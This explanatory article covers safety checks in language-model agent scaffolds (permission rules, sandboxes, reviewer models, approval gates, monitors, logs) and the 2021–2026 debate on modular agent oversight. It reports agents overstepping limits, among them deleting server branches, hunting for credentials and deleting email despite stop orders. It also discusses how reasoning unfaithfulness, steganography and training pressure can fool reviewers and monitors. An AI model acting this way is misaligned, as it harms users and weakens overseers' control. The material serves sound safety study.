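# Safety mechanisms built into language-model agent scaffolds: reviewers, approval gates, permissions, monitors and logs

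## What an agent scaffold is and where safety checks fit in it

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. The model itself only reads and produces text. Ordinary software, called the agent scaffold, gives the model its context, runs the actions it proposes and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. Companies that sell agents tend to call this software a harness. Seth Herd's 2024 LessWrong wiki entry, *Language model cognitive architecture*, gives "scaffold agents" as another name for the whole system and AutoGPT, a program from 2023, as the best-known example.

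Safety checks can be built into the scaffold because the model can act only through it. If a model proposes deleting a file, for example, the file is deleted only if the scaffold does it. Without changing the model, a developer can program the scaffold to refuse certain actions, send them to a second model or a person for review, monitor the run, or keep a record of it.

### The loop, on one example

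A coding agent may be asked to "clean up old branches", an example from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and the post adapts several entries from an internal log of the agent's misbehaviour. In the version-control program Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a shared body of code. Programmers keep copies of branches on their own machines, and a server (the "remote") holds the copies that the whole team uses. The request doesn't specify which copies to delete. Deleting an old branch from the user's own machine is routine, but deleting one from the server may destroy the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work.

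Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle for Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI, and Anthropic documents much the same cycle for Claude. On the branches it would run roughly like this (the counts are invented):

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may request, a note on the folder it is working in, and the user's sentence.
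2. The model reads the prompt and produces output. Plain text would end the loop and go to the user as an answer. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. This one requests a command that lists the branches on the server.
3. The scaffold runs the command and appends the result, forty branch names, to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces another tool call, which picks out the names that fit some pattern for "old". Twelve do.
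5. The model produces a command that deletes those twelve from the server. In a scaffold without checks, the command runs. The model then reports in plain text that it has tidied the repository, and the loop ends.

The first four steps do no harm. Real tasks are often much longer, and a complex one can chain dozens of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Near that limit, the scaffold compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which matters for safety.

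### Instructions and enforced checks

Suppose the user had added "don't touch anything on the server". This sentence becomes part of the prompt and makes the model less likely to produce the delete command. Nothing else in the loop changes, so if the model produces the command anyway, the scaffold runs it.

The scaffold checks each tool call against the rules in its settings and refuses any call they forbid, whatever led the model to make it. Anthropic explains in its documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt or a project file only shape what the model attempts.

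Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, experienced the difference in February 2026. She had set OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, to go through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails and continued while she typed increasingly blunt orders to stop over about three minutes. Those orders were also just text for the model to read, and Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer. Both the story and the diagnosis rest on Yue's own posts, but the diagnosis is plausible, since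 Anthropic warns users of its own agent that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation.

Some safety mechanisms combine instructions in the prompt with enforcement by the scaffold. Codex's scaffold describes the agent's limits in the prompt and also has the operating system enforce them on commands. The description reduces futile attempts, and the enforcement holds when the model doesn't follow the description. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions and treats "don't push" in the chat as a reason to block a push. The scaffold enforces the reviewer's decision, but the reviewer has to find the instruction in the transcript each time, so the protection can be lost if compaction removes it. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a rule that refuses the action.

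### Five places for a check

The earliest place for a safety check is before the run, when someone decides what the agent can reach. A permission rule is a fixed setting that allows one kind of tool call, refuses it, or requires the user's approval. Claude Code checks the refusal rules first, then the approval rules, then the rules that allow calls, and it applies the first match. A broad refusal therefore overrides a narrower permission. A rule against deleting branches on the server would prevent step 5 whenever it matched the command. However, the scaffold matches such rules against the text of a command, and most commands can be written in more than one way, so a rule can miss some versions. Anthropic cautions that a rule of this kind is not a security boundary around the program it names.

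A sandbox works a level lower. The operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and the same limits apply to any program the command starts. With the network closed, the delete command fails however the model phrased it. Legitimate uploads also fail, so Codex, as described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, asks for approval when a task needs to cross the boundary. OpenAI argues that the user no longer has to trust only the agent's intentions. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers the command-line tool that comes with Codex, while tools that a user connects from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Permission rules and sandboxes both prevent forbidden actions within their coverage.

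A reviewer is a separate model call that checks a proposed action and returns a verdict of allow or block. It runs after the model has proposed step 5 and before the scaffold runs it, so it can prevent a harmful action, but only as reliably as its verdicts are correct. Anthropic says its reviewer should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. A fixed rule cannot take that context into account, and the identical command would be fine if the user had named the twelve branches herself. When the verdict is "block", the scaffold returns the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, and the model typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

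At an approval gate, the scaffold stops and waits for a person to decide. Claude Code's prompt shows the command with a short description and offers yes, no and often a "don't ask again" option that turns one answer into a standing permission rule. Only the person knows what she meant by "old branches". The gate only pauses the action, so preventing it depends on her refusal, and she may not read the fortieth prompt of the afternoon as closely as the first, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

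A monitor examines the trajectory, the full sequence of steps in a run. Suppose the agent deletes the branches one at a time, each after a sensible-looking check of its date. A reviewer that judges single actions might approve every deletion, but a monitor can detect that the agent has deleted twelve branches the user never named. A live monitor can interrupt the run, though probably after some of the damage is done, while one that reads finished runs can only record the problem and raise an alarm. OpenAI added trajectory-level monitoring after a model trained for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access to the model before making the changes, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

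The action log comes last, and it records actions but does not prevent them. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine, so the user can later find the command that deleted the branches and the twelve branch names. A fuller log would also record who or what approved the action. Claude Code also copies files before it edits them and can restore the copies, but it cannot do this for remote systems, so the branches on the server stay deleted unless somebody has kept a copy. Logs may be more useful for preventing similar actions in the future. Anthropic took the branch case from a record of past incidents and designed its reviewer to block actions of that kind.

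### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's March 2026 post distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the branches can illustrate each of them.

In an overeager action, the agent understands the goal but does more to achieve it than the user authorised. It deletes the copies on the server because a thorough clean-up would include them. In another entry in Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials without asking. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, such as when it takes a colleague's branch for one of its own. In a prompt injection, text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent, so the deletion serves whoever planted the text. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own and uses the clean-up request as an opportunity to do so.

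These four causes can overlap. Anthropic first attributes the real branch deletion to a "misinterpreted instruction", which sounds more like an honest mistake, and then to overeagerness. The distinction may not matter much for a check on actions, because the branches are gone in either case and Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action. It matters more for a check that looks for signs of bad intent, because an overeager agent shows none and its reasoning reads like competent problem-solving.

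On the fourth source, Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it was speaking only of its own models. Four months later, OpenAI reported that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Its remedies included further work on the model's alignment as well as the monitor. Whether such persistence counts as misalignment or extreme overeagerness depends partly on how the terms are defined, and what OpenAI described could happen without the model having a hidden aim.

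### How often a check is wrong

A check that sorts actions into dangerous and harmless can make two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a reviewer lets through 4 of the dangerous actions and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 4/20, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%.

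The two rates have different denominators, so although the reviewer blocks only 5% of harmless actions, about three in four of the 65 actions it has blocked were harmless. If a task takes forty harmless actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action is blocked is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A scaffold that ended the run at every block would be nearly useless for long tasks, which is a good reason to return the refusal to the model and let it look for another way.

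Making a reviewer stricter usually lowers its false negative rate and raises its false positive rate. A check that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero. The two rates also apply to a person at an approval gate, whose "yes" to a dangerous command is a false negative. Both rates depend on how accurately the labellers judged what each user had authorised. For example, deleting the twelve branches is dangerous if the user meant the ones on her laptop and harmless if she meant the ones on the server.

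A check's error rates apply only while it is running, and users can turn some checks off. Claude Code has a bypass mode that turns off nearly all approval prompts, and Codex has a full-access setting that removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Vendors also change the defaults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a reviewer would replace the person at the approval gate as the standard setting on every subscription plan except Enterprise. It cited company tests in which the reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. In another example with invented numbers, a careful gate catches 95% of dangerous actions, but users leave it on in only half their runs. If dangerous actions are equally common whether or not the check is on, the gate stops 47.5% of them. The reviewer with the 20% false negative rate, left on in nine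 runs out of ten, stops 72%. A history of these mechanisms therefore has to cover both how well each check catches dangerous actions and how often people leave it on.

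## 2021 to 2024: the case that modular agents are easier to keep safe

Several years before companies sold coding agents with reviewers, a small group of researchers argued that such agents would be easier to keep safe than other forms of advanced AI because they are modular. The scaffold joins many separate model calls, which pass plans and results to one another in English, so a person or a second model can read a plan and stop it before the scaffold acts. Most of the argument appeared on LessWrong and related forums in 2022 and 2023, when agents could do little useful work and the researchers had almost no experimental evidence.

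### Goals and reasoning in plain language

An early version of this case appears in David Shapiro's book *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, which he announced in August 2021 in the thread *Coming Soon* on OpenAI's developer forum. A cognitive architecture is a design for a mind that combines separate parts, such as memory and planning. Developers usually give a learning system its aim as a mathematical function to maximise. Shapiro instead wrote the aim in English, citing the example of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek* whose central goal is to become more human. Shapiro's own system had the goals of reducing suffering, increasing prosperity and increasing understanding. According to Brendon Wong, who was designing a similar system in 2023, Shapiro also planned a store of knowledge from which the system could learn human values, with many examples for each value.

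Anyone can read a goal written in English and object to it. For example, Seth Herd, who later wrote the LessWrong wiki entry defining these systems, expected Shapiro's three goals to produce a world without humans, full of clever and prosperous AIs that don't suffer. But such a goal is only text, like the instruction "don't touch anything on the server", and nothing in the scaffold enforces it.

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety, proposed reading the model's reasoning as well as its goals, an approach she called externalised reasoning oversight. Researchers had recently found that language models solve logic problems better when prompted to write out their steps. Under her proposal, automated tools would scan these steps for deception or plans to gain power before the system acted on them. If the tools found any, they would block the action and raise an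 alarm.

Her proposal depends on three conditions: tests of whether the written steps really produce the answer, models that pass those tests, and overseers that can recognise bad reasoning. She had drafted some of the tests, and described even the whole set as far from foolproof.

AutoGPT, which appeared in the spring of 2023, gave the argument a concrete example. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center then had a team testing models for dangerous abilities, made the case that summer. In his view, a system like AutoGPT pursues its goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly, so the model's guess about what people find acceptable affects every step, and nobody has to write down a measurable target that the system could learn to exploit. Christiano also argued that when the scaffold supplies part of the ability, developers can reach a given level of usefulness with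 a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to have learned to deceive its trainers. He was more hesitant about whether developers should improve agents, because better ones would draw more investment into AI generally. He tentatively guessed that improving them was good on balance, but advised against speeding them up for the sake of safety.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who were then fellows at the Center for AI Safety, tried to quantify the benefit. In one of their examples, researchers trained a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, the researchers could just tell it to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and its model would not interpret that as flipping a brick.

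They then revised the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses control to an advanced AI, given that someone builds one. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of four steps. In the first revision, they took a "very substantial" reduction to mean dividing by ten and a "moderate" one to mean halving. In the second, they took the same terms to mean reductions of a half and a quarter.

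| Step | Carlsmith | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building safe systems is much harder than building unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

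The two revised figures differ by a factor of almost forty, entirely because of how the philosophers turned two adjectives into numbers. They offered the figures only as illustrations, and I think the table is most useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Both revisions assume that stating a goal in ordinary language largely removes the problem of specifying what people want, but Anthropic's agent, asked to "clean up old branches", still deleted branches that the user hadn't meant.

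Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based his role architectures on the way large human organisations divide up work. Different AI systems, or one model with different prompts, propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out in small stages. People choose among the plans, and each decision has limited stakes, so the system can tolerate occasional serious mistakes by its components. Wong, who called the general approach "safety-first cognitive architectures", listed Drexler's work with Shapiro's, Herd's and a more ambitious design by David Dalrymple, who wanted to check plans against a detailed simulation of the world. AutoGPT had very little of this structure. It planned and acted in one continuous loop, and the main check was a setting that let the user approve each proposed action.

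### Internal independent review

Herd made the most specific proposal in 2023. He had spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, and he saw that AutoGPT, unlike people, did not stop to consider the consequences before important decisions. He proposed internal independent review, in which the scaffold calls a fresh instance of a language model (a separate run) to review each plan. The fresh instance receives only the text that the scaffold gives it, so the planner's long train of reasoning can influence it only through the wording of the plan.

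On the request to clean up old branches, the review would go roughly as follows (the plan and the numbers are invented, while the order of the steps is Herd's):

1. The agent writes a plan: find every branch that nobody has changed for three months and delete it, both on the laptop and on the server.
2. The scaffold gives the plan and the agent's goals to a fresh instance and asks how likely the plan is to fulfil those goals. The goals include the user's request and any standing goals about avoiding harm.
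3. Further prompts ask how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect could be. One answer is that a colleague may lose unfinished work that exists only on the server.
4. New instances estimate the probability of that side effect, each from a differently worded question. They answer 30%, 50% and 40%.
5. Ordinary code averages the answers, which gives 40%, and compares the result with thresholds for likelihood and severity.
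6. Since the plan exceeds them, the scaffold asks the user what to do. For a less serious problem it could send the plan back to the planner with the possible failure written into the prompt, and the planner might then limit the deletion to the laptop.

A reader of the post asked whether the reviewer's danger score would feed into training. Herd replied that it would only affect the decision. Above some threshold, the agent wouldn't act, or would at least ask for human review, and a developer could prevent the user from overruling the review. This differs from constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, which as published has a model criticise draft answers against written principles and uses the improved answers as training data. Herd's reviewer uses criticism to stop or change a plan that the agent is about to carry out.

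Herd also expected the separation into instances to help against deliberate harm. An instance with a harmful plan would have to outsmart a system of other instances, most of which see only a small piece of the task. He compared this to a committee that brings in a new member for each question. Some forum writers feared that a model in a long conversation could slip from simulating a helpful character into simulating a villain who had only pretended to be helpful. Herd found this somewhat convincing, and argued that short prompts and frequent fresh starts would limit the damage.

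Herd did not think the review was reliable enough to let an agent run unattended. He wanted to combine it with explicit safety goals, training that makes harmful proposals rarer, and people and other AI systems reading the transcripts, as Lanham had proposed. He also warned that a review against stated goals can't detect when the agent understands those goals differently from the person who wrote them. The instances in step 3 bring up the colleague's work only because the prompt includes a question about side effects.

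Herd's reviewer checks plans, whereas the commercial reviewers released from December 2025 onward mostly check single actions, which come after the plan and are easier to define. A plan shows more of the agent's purpose, but the agent may depart from it if a command returns an unexpected result.

### The argument that developers would adopt it anyway

Many safety proposals ask companies to give up speed, money or capability, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. Herd thought internal review would be an exception. His argument can be set out in four steps:

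1. Agents that check whether their plans will work perform better, so developers will build a review for efficacy and it will pay for itself.
2. The same machinery can review a plan for safety with a few extra prompts, so the additional cost is small.
3. Developers will voluntarily adopt safety measures that cost them little.
4. Therefore developers of agents will probably review plans for safety without anyone forcing them to.

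Herd had some experimental support for the first premise. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, a program prompts GPT-4 for several partial solutions to a problem, has it evaluate them, and pursues the promising ones. The method raised GPT-4's success rate at the "game of 24", an arithmetic puzzle, from 4% to 74%. But an arithmetic puzzle has a definite answer and a wrong attempt does no harm, so the result shows only that models can benefit from evaluating their own steps. Herd acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no general-purpose agent yet used such methods.

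The second premise depends on what the scaffold reviews. Herd guessed that an agent near human ability would make anywhere from hundreds to millions of model calls while developing a useful plan. If a plan takes 1,000 calls and its review takes eight, the review adds 0.8%. If each action takes one call and its review takes eight, the agent needs nine times as many calls as it would without review. The same review can therefore add little to an agent's running expenses or make them prohibitive, depending on how often it runs and how large a model it uses. Herd expected developers to save money by giving less critical reasoning to smaller models, and could only hope that they wouldn't count the safety review as less critical.

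Efficacy and safety also conflict when a plan is overeager, although the premise treats them as compatible. They often are, since a plan that wrecks the user's files is also a bad plan. But a reviewer that scores the branch plan for efficacy may prefer deletion on both the laptop and the server, because that leaves fewer old branches. When an efficacy review correctly rejects a plan, the user saves time, whereas a correct safety rejection may benefit a colleague who never hears about it, while the user notices only the delay.

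Herd saw at least part of this problem. He wrote that an agent's creators would feel indirect pressure to avoid "a review process that spends excess resources and vetoes too many plans", and called this a substantial caveat. He replied that any realistic approach to advanced AI would face similar pressure against its safety measures. That is a fair defence of internal review against rival proposals, but it gives less support to the third premise, because developers can still weaken an easily built measure after the first complaints. He also noticed a second pressure. When the underlying model is better trained, developers see the review catch problems less often, so they have less everyday reason to spend resources on it.

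Herd valued the proposal in large part because developers might adopt it. He thought some other routes to safe AI were more secure in theory, but they required developers to stop their current work and start on something completely different. The products of 2025 and 2026 are the evidence for whether companies adopted reviews voluntarily and kept them under commercial pressure.

### Shared blind spots

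A reviewer helps only if it notices what the planner missed. When both are instances of the same model, they have the same training and may have the same gaps. Suppose an agent produces a harmful plan in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful plans. The agent then carries out a harmful plan in

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001

of its runs, or 1 in 10,000. If shared blind spots raise the miss rate to 60%, the figure becomes

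0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. Over a million runs that is 600 harmful plans instead of 100. The reviewer still prevents 400 of the 1,000, so it is worth having, but it provides far less protection than its score on an ordinary test suggested.

Even a good reviewer can miss 60% of a planner's harmful plans. Suppose five in nine of those plans come from a blind spot that the planner and reviewer share, so the reviewer misses all of them, and it misses only 10% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 5/9 + (4/9 × 0.10), or 60%. A tester who writes harmful plans by hand might never include one from the blind spot, and would then measure a miss rate of 10%. Developers need to know the miss rate on harmful plans that the planner actually produces, and they can estimate it only by collecting such plans.

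Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If their errors were independent, two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful plans would together miss 1%, leaving 1 harmful plan in 100,000 runs. In the example with the shared gap, both miss the same five in nine harmful plans, so adding the second reviewer only lowers the miss rate from 60% to 56%. The averaging in Herd's step 5 has the same limit. It smooths out random differences between the estimates, but if every instance underestimates the danger for the same reason, the average will be too low.

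Herd admitted that existing models had "dramatic blind spots", and his main remedy was to ask about a plan from several angles. He also suggested using different types of model, as did a reader of Lanham's proposal, who wanted overseers trained and prompted in different ways. Both remedies should reduce the overlap in blind spots, but neither removes it if the models learned from much the same text. I don't see how anyone in 2023 could have known how much overlap would remain.

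John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty in response to Lanham. Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing forests or using pesticides, and an AI might do comparable damage without ever thinking about the people affected. An overseer would then find nothing to object to in the AI's reasoning, and would itself have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan. Lanham replied that her proposal was aimed at reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that other failures would need other solutions.

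Internal review does somewhat better here, because its questions cover side effects directly, whether or not the plan mentions them. Wentworth's answer to a similar suggestion was that nobody will think of all the right questions in advance. This seems a serious problem for a plan that transforms the world, but a coding agent's dangerous side effects are more familiar, such as lost data and leaked passwords, and a developer can add a question after each incident. The deleted branches are a small-scale example of what Wentworth described.

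### Reasoning that misleads the reviewer

Oversight of written reasoning assumes that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its result. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that this was sometimes untrue of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. When a prompt hinted at one answer, the models could argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a language agent wouldn't receive prompts biased in this way, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same errors when they tried to reproduce the result.

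Their first reply looks weak for an agent that works with real users and web pages, because a user may well write "I think the old branches are all dead", and a prompt injection is biased on purpose. The second reply concerns an informal test of one model. Lanham returned to the question in July 2023 in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which summarised two papers from Anthropic. The researchers proposed ways to measure whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They found that it sometimes did and sometimes didn't, depending on the task and the size of the model. A developer would therefore have to measure this for each new model.

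Herd thought developers could reduce the problem by giving each instance a smaller piece of the task, leaving less room for a long and misleading argument. Internal review also has an advantage over Lanham's method, because the reviewer can judge a plan without trusting the reasons for it. A plan that includes deleting twelve branches from a server is risky whether or not the planner's explanation is sincere. The advantage disappears when the plan is vague and the reviewer has to rely on the explanation to work out what the agent will do.

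A more troubling possibility is that a model could learn to write text that looks harmless to a reader but carries other information to later steps, which researchers call steganography. Herd replied that training pressure would usually add information to the text rather than reverse its meaning, so a description of a helpful plan is unlikely to become a code for a harmful one. One of Lanham's readers argued that if developers reward a model for correct conclusions, it gains from packing more into each word than people do, and its language can gradually move away from ordinary English without anything resembling a secret code. Lanham warned that training a model to produce reasoning that people approve of could teach it to disguise reasoning they wouldn't approve of.

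In 2023 both sides were largely speculating about this. Two years later, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations still considered written reasoning worth monitoring. They acknowledged that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

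The wording of a plan can also mislead a reviewer, for instance by presenting the plan favourably. Herd saw no obvious reason for a model to do this unprompted, and left the remaining risk to the people and systems reviewing the transcripts from outside. His reply doesn't cover wording that comes from someone else. If a web page influences the planner, text from the page can end up in the plan and reach the reviewer too.

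### Training by reinforcement learning

Part of Herd's optimism depended on how developers made agents in 2023. AutoGPT was a program built around a finished model, and running it did not change the model. Herd argued that if developers did no further reinforcement learning, there would be "no direct optimization pressure for the network to be deceptive or misaligned". In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a system for good results and adjusts it to do more of whatever produced them. An agent rewarded for completing tasks can learn to treat a reviewer as an obstacle and write plans that get past it.

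The reader who had asked about danger scores doubted that the premise would last. He called continuous reinforcement learning for the agent's outer loop a "no-brainer" for capability. He proposed instead training the agent first, freezing it before release, and using the reviewer only afterwards, so that the agent never learns from the reviewer's decisions. Herd shared the worry and hoped developers wouldn't use continuous reinforcement learning, because it would bring back all the difficulties of optimising a goal that nobody has carefully defined. A commenter on Christiano's post predicted more broadly that AI would develop through more reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, with less of the transparent division into steps that Christiano's case depended on.

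The sceptics were right about the direction of development. In late 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and o3, models whose written reasoning it had improved with reinforcement learning, and Herd later acknowledged that training had produced better results than scripts that guide a model through its reasoning. Agents built on such models no longer fit his premise. They also don't fit Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that the model inside an agent doesn't know its outputs drive actions and so has no reason to mislead. A modern coding agent's prompt makes clear that the model's outputs drive actions.

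I think this weakens the reassuring part of the case more than the mechanism itself. A scaffold can still call a reviewer however the planner was trained, and a planner under stronger pressure to succeed probably has more need of a reviewer. But the developer can no longer assume that harmful plans are random accidents. If training has favoured plans that reviewers approve, the planner's and reviewer's errors become correlated for that reason as well as through their shared blind spots. Keeping the reviewer out of training, as the reader suggests, addresses this problem but deprives the developer of useful feedback.

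### The first tests

By the end of 2023, researchers had begun to test agents and checks directly. Testing an agent on the open internet can itself do harm, so Naihin and colleagues, in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023), put a language-model monitor between AutoGPT and its actions. The monitor examined each action in context, stopped the test if the agent crossed a safety boundary, and ranked and logged suspicious behaviour for people to review later. The researchers first measured how well the monitor identified unsafe behaviour from a simulated adversarial agent, then used it in real tests of AutoGPT.

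The design could block actions like a reviewer and keep records like a log, which showed that a scaffold from that period could do both. It was weaker evidence of how often a reviewer misses unsafe behaviour in ordinary use, because the unsafe behaviour came from a simulation that researchers had built to be unsafe. Such behaviour may be easier to recognise than a mistake that planner and monitor are both inclined to make.

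*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system that uses a language model to imitate an agent's tools. Testing an agent on a real bank account or server is dangerous, and building a realistic copy of each takes a lot of work. In ToolEmu, when the agent requests a bank transfer, the model writes a reply that the bank's software might give, and no money moves. A second language model then checks the whole run for risky actions. The paper's 144 test cases cover 36 sets of tools, and many give the agent an incomplete instruction.

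An agent based on GPT-4 failed in 39.4% of the cases. Adding safety requirements to its prompt reduced this to 23.9%, the lowest rate of any agent the researchers tested. They had chosen situations where failure was likely and serious, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent causes harm in normal work and shouldn't replace the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example.

The evaluator was also a language model, so the researchers had people check its work. They found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be real failures outside the emulation. If that share applied equally to the safest agent, its failure rate would fall from 23.9% to about 16%. Nearly one alarm in three was false, which is tolerable in a test whose results a person reads afterwards but would be much less tolerable in a reviewer that interrupts the user's work at every alarm.

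ToolEmu provided evidence on two of Herd's assumptions, though it did not test his review, because no separate model blocked actions before the emulator ran them. Capable models with safety goals in their prompts still made risky choices often enough to need a further check, and a language model could recognise many of those choices when it read the record of the run. Neither study measured how often a fresh instance of a model misses harmful plans made by the same model, which is the most important measure for internal review.

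### Herd's restatement as System 2 alignment

In early 2025 Herd revised the argument for models like o1 and o3 and called the result System 2 alignment. The name follows "System 2 safety", a term that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, used in 2023. In psychology, "System 2" means slow, deliberate thinking. Herd now considered his earlier picture of a scripted review somewhat out of date. Developers could also train a model to review its own plans, although he still saw a use for a separate instance as reviewer.

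The economic argument was the same but broader. Developers want agents that think carefully, notice their mistakes and don't waste money on useless lines of thought, and the same methods can be used for safety at little extra cost. Herd illustrated the value of catching mistakes by calculating that an agent that completes each step of a task correctly 90% of the time gets five steps in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). He argued that people also make many errors, and manage long projects largely because they check their work. Review would also cost less if the agent could tell important decisions from trivial ones and examined only the important ones closely, giving the rest a brief check.

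Herd had a real example of a developer applying a capability method to safety. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about the company's written safety rules before answering. OpenAI first had a model answer requests with the rules in its prompt, then removed the rules from the prompt and trained the model on the resulting reasoning and answers. It then used reinforcement learning, with a second model that had access to the rules scoring the answers. Herd found OpenAI's tests fairly convincing, but noted that rule-following seemed to improve much less than mathematics and coding. The example supports his claim that developers will reuse their own methods. It doesn't directly support the runtime review of 2023, because the second model scores answers during training and doesn't block an agent's actions.

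Herd still preferred a separate reviewer to self-review. An agent asked "do you really want to do this?" just after making a plan will usually say yes, for the same reasons it made the plan. A fresh instance might even understand a planner whose written reasoning had drifted away from plain English, since both come from the same model. But he warned that intensive reinforcement learning could move nearly all the useful thinking out of the text, and that a review that then appeared to work would be dangerous because nobody could easily tell whether it was really working.

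Herd also noted that his 2023 proposal had not addressed what happens after the reviewer blocks something. A thoroughly trained agent may simply resume the same line of thought. He had no good solution and expected developers to look for one for their own reasons. He also worried that outsiders who read the transcripts would do it sloppily and provide as much false security as real security.

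## 2023 to 2026: asking a person before each action

In 2023 AutoGPT normally stopped after each action and waited for its user. According to the instructions in AutoGPT's *Auto GPT*, the user could type "y" to authorise one command, "y" and a number to authorise that many in a row, or "n" to quit, and could also write feedback for the model. Someone who authorised ten commands at once had seen at most the first, because the model had not yet produced the other nine.

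AutoGPT's continuous mode removed the prompts altogether. The developers put a skull beside it in their user guide, called it "potentially dangerous" and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user wouldn't usually authorise. On LessWrong, the post *Auto GPT open sourced disaster* quoted the warning and added "Super safe and super good." One reader had watched somebody run the program with administrator rights because it wouldn't work on that computer without them. Three years later, Claude Code has close equivalents of all these settings, including single approvals, standing permissions and a bypass mode.

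In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended human approval for decisions where even a small chance of error is too much. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. If the assistant had needed approval for purchases, she would have had a chance to refuse. Shavit and colleagues also recommended a ledger of the agent's actions, which covers far more of them because a user can read it later without slowing the agent down. They accepted review after the fact on the condition that those actions be easier to undo.

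Shavit and colleagues also warned that users may lack the context to understand what they are approving, and that users with many approvals to get through give each one less thought. They asked whether something like a minimum review time could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", but did not answer the question. In 2023 hardly anyone had an agent useful enough to produce the data needed to answer it.

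### What triggers a prompt, and what the person sees

In a coding agent, the scaffold usually decides when to ask for approval, based on the type of tool call. Claude Code's original default was to ask before running a command or modifying a file, but not before reading or searching files. Because the model doesn't make this decision, it can't skip the prompt by misjudging how risky an action is. The drawback is the number of prompts, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds a day for developers. A command that runs the tests and a command that deletes twelve branches from the server both stop the agent, and they look much alike on the screen. Codex produces fewer prompts because it mainly asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox.

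Browser agents rely much more on the model to decide when to ask. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that shops, makes bookings and sends email through a web browser. According to the *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company sorted the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. It then trained the model to ask before the riskier ones, such as completing a purchase or deleting a calendar event. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Operator's standing instructions, which the researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. In them, OpenAI told the model to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, and not to ask about intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

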